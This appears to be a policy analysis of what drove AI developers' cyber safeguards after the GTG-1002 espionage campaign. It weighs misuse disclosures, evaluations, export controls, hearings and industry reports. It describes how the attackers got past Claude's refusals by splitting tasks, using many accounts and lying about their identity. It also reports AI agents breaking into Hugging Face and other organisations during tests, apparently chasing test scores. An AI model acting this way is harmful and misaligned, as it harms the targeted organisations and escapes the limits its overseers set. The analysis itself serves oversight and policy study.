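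Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could all reasonably have concluded that GTG-1002 fell below their thresholds. The campaign left uncertain how much AI had helped the attackers beyond what public research and existing tools offered. Amazon's threshold comes closest to measuring this, since it counts only that additional help. Microsoft also had a Critical level, which covered expert attackers using novel strategies against hardened targets, but GTG-1002's strategy was novel mainly in how it used AI.

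The campaign was a bigger problem for xAI's reasoning. According to METR, the company relied on its "basic refusal policy" to prevent cyber misuse because its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional. Claude had made mistakes that a professional would be unlikely to make, but it did most of the technical work in successful intrusions, because people checked its results. GTG-1002 had also used a simple lie to get past a model trained to refuse. xAI said it would reassess the risk with future releases and was still working out which steps in an attack it could effectively block.

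## Whether misuse reports, evaluations or laws drove the changes

When Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, California had just passed a law requiring safety frameworks, and OpenAI's models had nearly tripled their scores on capture-the-flag tests in three months. The disclosure, the law or the test results could each explain a safeguard that a developer introduced that winter. Asking four questions about each change helps separate these causes.

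### Four tests of cause

The developer's stated reason is the most direct evidence of what drove a change, but companies choose what to publish. A company launching a model can benefit from calling it powerful enough to need new safeguards, but has little to gain from reminding customers that spies used an earlier one.

A change can be a response to the campaign only if it wasn't already under way when the company learned of the campaign, and that date differs by company. Anthropic knew from mid-September, so even a change in October could be a response. OpenAI may also have known before the public did. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with other leading AI labs, though he didn't say when.

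One test of whether an incident prompted a change is whether the change addresses a weakness the incident exposed. GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting its work into harmless-looking pieces, spreading them over many accounts and lying about who was asking. If a change would have hindered none of this, the campaign probably didn't cause it. A change that would have hindered it is weaker evidence that the campaign was the cause, because a safeguard such as an identity check is useful against all sorts of malicious users.

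One test of whether an AI-run intrusion led a developer to change its safeguards is whether developers without such an incident made the same change. OpenAI had banned hackers before, but it hadn't reported a campaign in which its model carried out most of the intrusion. If OpenAI made the same change as Anthropic, Anthropic's incident probably wasn't necessary for that change. This test can understate the influence of Anthropic's report, however, because OpenAI's staff could read it and worry about a similar attack using their own models.

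| Change | Stated reason | Timing | Fit with the incident | Developers without such an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's better classifiers and early-detection prototypes, autumn 2025 | The campaign | During and after it, building on existing work | Good: split tasks, many accounts | OpenAI already had monitoring across its products |
| Google's stronger classifiers and Gemini training, 2025 | PROMPTFLUX | After Google found the malware | Good for openly suspicious prompts, poor for harmless-looking ones | No clear equivalent |
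| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | California's SB 53 | Governor signed the law before the disclosure | Covers cyber offence, but answers no specific weakness | OpenAI published one in May 2026 |
| OpenAI's trusted-access programme, announced December 2025 | Rising test scores | Four weeks after the disclosure | Good: false claims about identity | OpenAI was such a developer |
| Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, limits of acting alone | After the disclosure | None: the rewrite dropped cyber operations | No clear equivalent |
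| Anthropic's probes, blocking and user verification, February to April 2026 | A new model's abilities, then "ongoing safety commitments" | After the disclosure | Good: misleading wording, false claims about identity | OpenAI began verifying users in February |
| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's ability to find and exploit flaws | After the disclosure | Weak: GTG-1002 relied mostly on known methods | OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber the same month |
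| Anthropic's extra classifier for Fable 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak that led to US export controls | After the disclosure | Weak: Amazon researchers found the jailbreak | No clear equivalent |
| OpenAI's High and Critical ratings, February and September 2026 | Test results | After the disclosure, using definitions from April 2025 | Weak: the tests measured the model, not its users | OpenAI was such a developer |

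### Where misuse evidence had the clearest effect

The case that misuse drove the changes is strongest in the first two rows. Anthropic and Google said they had improved detection because of what they found, and the improvements suited the problem. Graham said in written testimony that Anthropic added mitigations "during and after the campaign", so some were added before the public had heard of the campaign.

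The campaign probably sped up work that Anthropic had already started. On 3 October 2025, Anthropic said in *Building AI for cyber defenders* that it was already using "organization-level summarization" to look beyond single prompts. Developers need this sort of technique against attackers who split up tasks. Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 only two or three weeks earlier, and it described the technique as part of a continuing effort based on both investigations and evaluations.

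The study of 832 banned accounts links misuse to safeguards more directly than any other source. Guru and colleagues wrote that their findings "have shaped how we detect, investigate, and disrupt AI-enabled cyber misuse." Anthropic had updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk users and was expanding its probes to cover the behaviour that set those users apart. It was also developing ways to spot an agent that carries out many steps on its own or decides where to go next inside a network. Such behaviour made GTG-1002 unusual, and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for it.

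This is good evidence that misuse in general influenced detection, but weaker evidence about the espionage campaign, which is one of hundreds of cases in the study. The study also found that the share of users with medium or higher risk scores rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. That rise would have given Anthropic reason to improve its classifiers even without GTG-1002, although its staff acknowledged that better detection might account for part of the increase.

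Guru and colleagues also mention real-time blocking, the Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing when describing how Anthropic was using the study, but they don't say that the banned accounts prompted these measures. They say Glasswing's purpose was to study the offensive abilities of Anthropic's most capable model before attackers could use anything similar.

OpenAI launched its access programme in February, and Anthropic followed in April. This order is the best evidence that the campaign wasn't the main cause of the new access rules. GTG-1002 had lied to Claude about its identity, so Anthropic had the most obvious reason to start checking who its users were. Anthropic might have taken longer to build its programme, but if the campaign had been the main cause, the company whose model was misused should have moved at least as fast as OpenAI.

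Legal requirements best explain why Anthropic and OpenAI published compliance documents. Both companies cited them as the reason, although only Anthropic had dealt with a campaign like GTG-1002's. The European Code, which requires signatories to consider cyber offence, may also explain why Anthropic's compliance framework covers that risk while its voluntary policy sets no threshold for it. Neither the Code nor SB 53 explains the details of the new safeguards, which SB 53 leaves largely to the companies.

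### The evidence from evaluations

Anthropic's November disclosure cited evaluations before real attacks. It opened by recalling the company's recent argument that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. Anthropic based that argument on "systematic evaluations showing cyber capabilities doubling in six months", then added that it had also been tracking real attacks. The order alone doesn't prove much, but Graham similarly told Congress that the campaign was "one data point on a trendline".

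The doubling comes from the October post. Anthropic gave each model ten attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a set taken from capture-the-flag competitions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9 percent of the challenges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, released only two months earlier, did with ten.

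"Cyber capabilities doubling" overstates this result. The phrase refers to a score on 37 challenges, which has reached 76.5 percent and so can't double again. Anthropic had also assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so some of the gain was deliberate. The company said it had avoided training the model in clearly offensive skills such as advanced exploitation, but attackers can also use a model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

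Another test in the same post, CyberGym, is closer to real work because it uses real open-source software. Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5 percent of projects on the first attempt, compared with about 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found them in more than 33 percent. A test that allows one attempt can therefore badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do. Repeated attempts are also cheap, with 30 costing about $45 on the related task of reproducing known flaws.

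In its October post, Anthropic based its conclusion about an inflection point on both test results and misuse, which it called "lines of evidence". It cited that summer's extortion case and an espionage operation against telecommunications infrastructure. Its investigators already knew about GTG-1002 by then, though the post doesn't mention the campaign. So the argument that Anthropic reached its conclusion from evaluations before the campaign is weaker than the November disclosure makes it seem.

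Through 2026, test results gave developers more reason to act. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling, measured by the time human experts need for them. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, the estimated doubling time fell from eight months to four. That change raises growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to eightfold.

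The institute warned that its sample was small and that it had little human data for the hardest tasks, according to the news article *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. It also found that leaving out any one model changed the estimate by less than a month, so the trend doesn't depend on a single exceptional result. METR's estimate of roughly four months for software tasks makes the institute's figure easier to believe, though it isn't a measurement of hacking.

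Claude Mythos Preview was the clearest case of test results leading to a restriction. IAPS reports that Anthropic's assessments and independent evaluations pointed to significant advances in finding flaws, writing exploits and automating attacks. Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations before any attacker was known to have used it, so misuse of Mythos can't have been the reason.

Early users gave a more modest account. In Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026), a representative of the networking company Cisco said that the new models worked best with "mature red teamers and a harness", meaning experienced testers and good supporting software. Some of the UK institute's tests also used a budget of 100 million tokens, which not every attacker could afford. GTG-1002 had skilled operators and its own framework, and a state could presumably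 pay for the tokens. The test results were therefore most worrying in relation to attackers like GTG-1002, which Anthropic had already encountered.

Developers also introduced most of the new safeguards alongside new models. Anthropic introduced its probes with Claude Opus 4.6 and automatic blocking with Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI opened its trusted-access pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex. This timing fits the explanation that evaluations drove the changes, because developers test a model and have to decide how to respond to the results before releasing it. But a launch is also a convenient time to introduce safeguards that were started for another reason. A team that began building a classifier in November because of GTG-1002 might well have finished it in time for a February launch.

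### What Congress did

On 26 November, thirteen days after the disclosure, three Republican chairmen asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. They also wrote to Google and to Quantum Xchange, an encryption company, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), which first reported the request, noted that his testimony would be the first by an Anthropic executive before Congress about the campaign.

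The letter put little pressure on Anthropic to change. In it, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) called the campaign "consequential for U.S. homeland security", repeated many of Anthropic's findings, and credited AI providers with "strong safeguards" and a rapid response. The committee asked Amodei to confirm his attendance by 3 December but did not ask Anthropic to adopt any safeguard.

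Graham, not Amodei, represented Anthropic at the hearing on 17 December, alongside Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange and the investor Michael Coates. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," according to *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, an article by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

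Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, pressed Graham on why Anthropic had needed about two weeks to notice the attack, and suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. (Such a flag would also catch honest security staff.) He then asked the witnesses whether the country should set baseline standards for commercial AI. Hansen described Google's Secure AI Framework, which is voluntary. Magaziner's time then ran out, but LaMonica McIver, a Democrat from New Jersey, later asked about the risks of leaving AI unregulated. Coates favoured clear rules and transparency but warned that a patchwork of state regulations could cause problems in cybersecurity. Ogles then raised the question of what regulation should look like, and called the hearing the beginning of "a very large conversation".

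Among the other members, several Democrats criticised President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Morgan Luttrell, a Republican from Texas, said the technology was moving too fast for Congress to regulate. Graham asked for more government testing of models, better channels for sharing information about threats, and continued limits on chip exports. None of these would have required Anthropic to change how it screened its customers.

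The hearing may still have had some effect, since an executive who must explain a failure in public wants improvements to describe. Graham did describe some, but Anthropic had announced most of them in November. OpenAI, which wasn't on the committee's list of invited companies, announced the largest change of that period a week before the hearing. If congressional attention had been the main cause, Google would have been more likely than OpenAI to make such an announcement.

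The committee held a follow-up hearing on frontier models, AI agents and AI coding tools on 4 June 2026. In her opening remarks, Sandra Joyce said her Google team builds a picture of the threats in order to disrupt adversaries (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Anthropic was already blocking cyber requests and had withheld Mythos Preview by then, so the hearing came too late to have caused either.

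The executive branch had much more influence when it used its legal powers. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models within days of releasing them and to train a new classifier. Computer Weekly also reported a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which expected the most advanced models to "exceed current industry expectations". The controls and the warning were mainly about what new models could do, not the espionage campaign.

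### What developers did through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also put pressure on one another. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was working with other labs on a shared understanding of threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Three months after the GTG-1002 disclosure, the Frontier Model Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report on how its members handle cyber risk. It describes an emerging consensus around two dangers: models that help people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks without people. GTG-1002 falls between the two because its operators were skilled and kept making decisions.

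The Forum noted that frameworks generally don't set thresholds for how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggested that these groups might at first gain less from AI than novices would. That is plausible when AI supplies knowledge, since a state hacker already knows how to break into a network, but less convincing when it supplies labour, which seems to be what Claude mainly provided to GTG-1002.

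The report's table of thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, still included Anthropic's old entry on cyber operations, which referred to "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Anthropic's new policy, which dropped that entry, took effect eleven days after the Forum published the report. If the campaign had pushed the industry towards stricter written thresholds, Anthropic would probably have kept the wording that best described the campaign.

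The Forum advises developers to use threat intelligence and incident reports to update their threat models (their accounts of who might attack and how). A developer then uses the threat model to decide what to test. An incident could therefore affect a safeguard by changing an evaluation, and the developer would truthfully cite the evaluation as its reason.

The Forum has also set up a way for developers to share threat information, as its executive director told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*. The Forum's *Publications* lists a May 2026 paper on information sharing and incident response and a June paper on security practices for AI agents. These subjects fit both what GTG-1002 did and the growing use of agents in general, so the titles can't show which concern came first.

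### When the developers' own agents broke in

In the summer of 2026, developers stopped some of their own work, which they hadn't done after GTG-1002. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test in July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release.

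At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has since resumed testing, according to a headline on the page of ITPro's *AI is raising the stakes for cyber professionals*.

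In its November 2025 disclosure of the espionage campaign, Anthropic asked why it should continue to develop and release models that attackers could misuse on this scale. It answered that defenders needed the same abilities, pointing out that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence, and it didn't announce any pause.

The severity of the harm doesn't explain the difference very well. GTG-1002 deliberately stole sensitive information from several organisations, whereas METR found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly focused on how their test was scored. Nothing published shows that the summer incidents did more damage than the espionage campaign, although a break-in at Hugging Face could have spread widely because many others depend on the software and models it hosts.

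Growth in the models' abilities is a better explanation. Ten months passed between the detection of GTG-1002 and the attack on Hugging Face. If the length of the tasks that models could complete doubled every four months, it would have grown almost sixfold in that time. A developer might reasonably accept a risk from a model that makes up passwords but not, later, from a much more reliable one.

But outsiders were also misusing models during those ten months. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters used agents to do nearly all the work of a large data theft, and a lone activist broke into at least 14 organisations. Anthropic disrupted both operations, and neither is known to have led to a halt in training. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers' models may have been weaker than those in the summer tests, but it suggests that greater capability alone wasn't enough to make a developer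 stop.

Who was responsible probably mattered most. A developer can respond to a customer's attack by banning the customer and still serve everyone else, but if an attack comes from its own test, it has to stop or repair the test. It would also find a second break-in much harder to defend once it knew about the first.

The practical effect of a pause also differed between 2025 and 2026. Pausing training in September 2025 wouldn't have stopped GTG-1002, which was using a released product. The equivalent step would have been to withdraw Claude Code, which would have hurt many honest programmers. In the summer of 2026, agents had escaped from tests and training runs, so stopping some of those runs addressed the problem directly and deprived few defenders of anything.

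Anthropic may therefore have considered the espionage campaign important even though there was no halt in 2025. The lack of a halt shows that, so far, a developer's most drastic response has followed its own failures rather than its customers' crimes.

### How misuse reports might have mattered more

The published reasons may understate the influence of misuse. Anthropic's threat-intelligence team works inside the part of the company that builds safeguards, and Anthropic says the team investigates real misuse to improve defences. An investigator who finds a gap could tell a colleague, who could then change a classifier without anyone publishing the reason.

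Two Anthropic publications share an author, which is a small piece of evidence for this. Kyla Guru was the lead author of the study of banned accounts. She also co-wrote, with Carlini and colleagues, the February 2026 announcement of the cyber probes, which justified them by citing the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6. At least one person who worked on the announcement was therefore also studying real attackers, though this doesn't show what she contributed to the design of the probes.

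A campaign could also have changed what managers were willing to pay for. Automatic blocking costs a developer money and annoys its customers. A safety team might have wanted it for years but persuaded managers only when it could point to a real break-in. The company would then have approved the budget because of the campaign, although the test scores would still explain why it needed the safeguard.

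OpenAI's failure to mention GTG-1002 in December is only modest evidence that the campaign had no influence, because OpenAI had its own reasons to keep quiet. Citing a rival's report would have meant endorsing an account it might not have been able to check, and drawing attention to a danger that its own products also posed.

This argument is reasonable, but it could be made about almost any cause that a company didn't mention. A private test result or a customer's complaint may have influenced managers just as much. Identifying causes beyond the published reasons would require internal records.

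The most useful documents would be Anthropic's plans for cyber safeguards from August and December 2025. If user verification and automatic blocking appeared only in the December plan, and GTG-1002 was given as a reason, the campaign mattered far more than Anthropic's announcements suggest. If both were already in the August plan with the same launch dates, it mattered much less. Requests for staff and computing power would show whether the campaign changed the size of the effort, even if it didn't change the plan.

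For OpenAI, the key records would be those showing when it received Anthropic's indicators, and any drafts of the trusted-access programme written before then. Its threat models from before and after November would show whether it added the threat of a skilled group splitting its work across accounts, and whether it then changed its tests.

Anthropic presumably still has logs of the campaign, and could also test this by replaying them through the classifiers it used in September 2025 and each later version. If detection of GTG-1002's pattern improved sharply in the first few updates, before the company released a much more capable model, that would be good evidence that the campaign had guided those updates. The replay would also show how much sooner Anthropic would catch the same group today, a figure it has never published.
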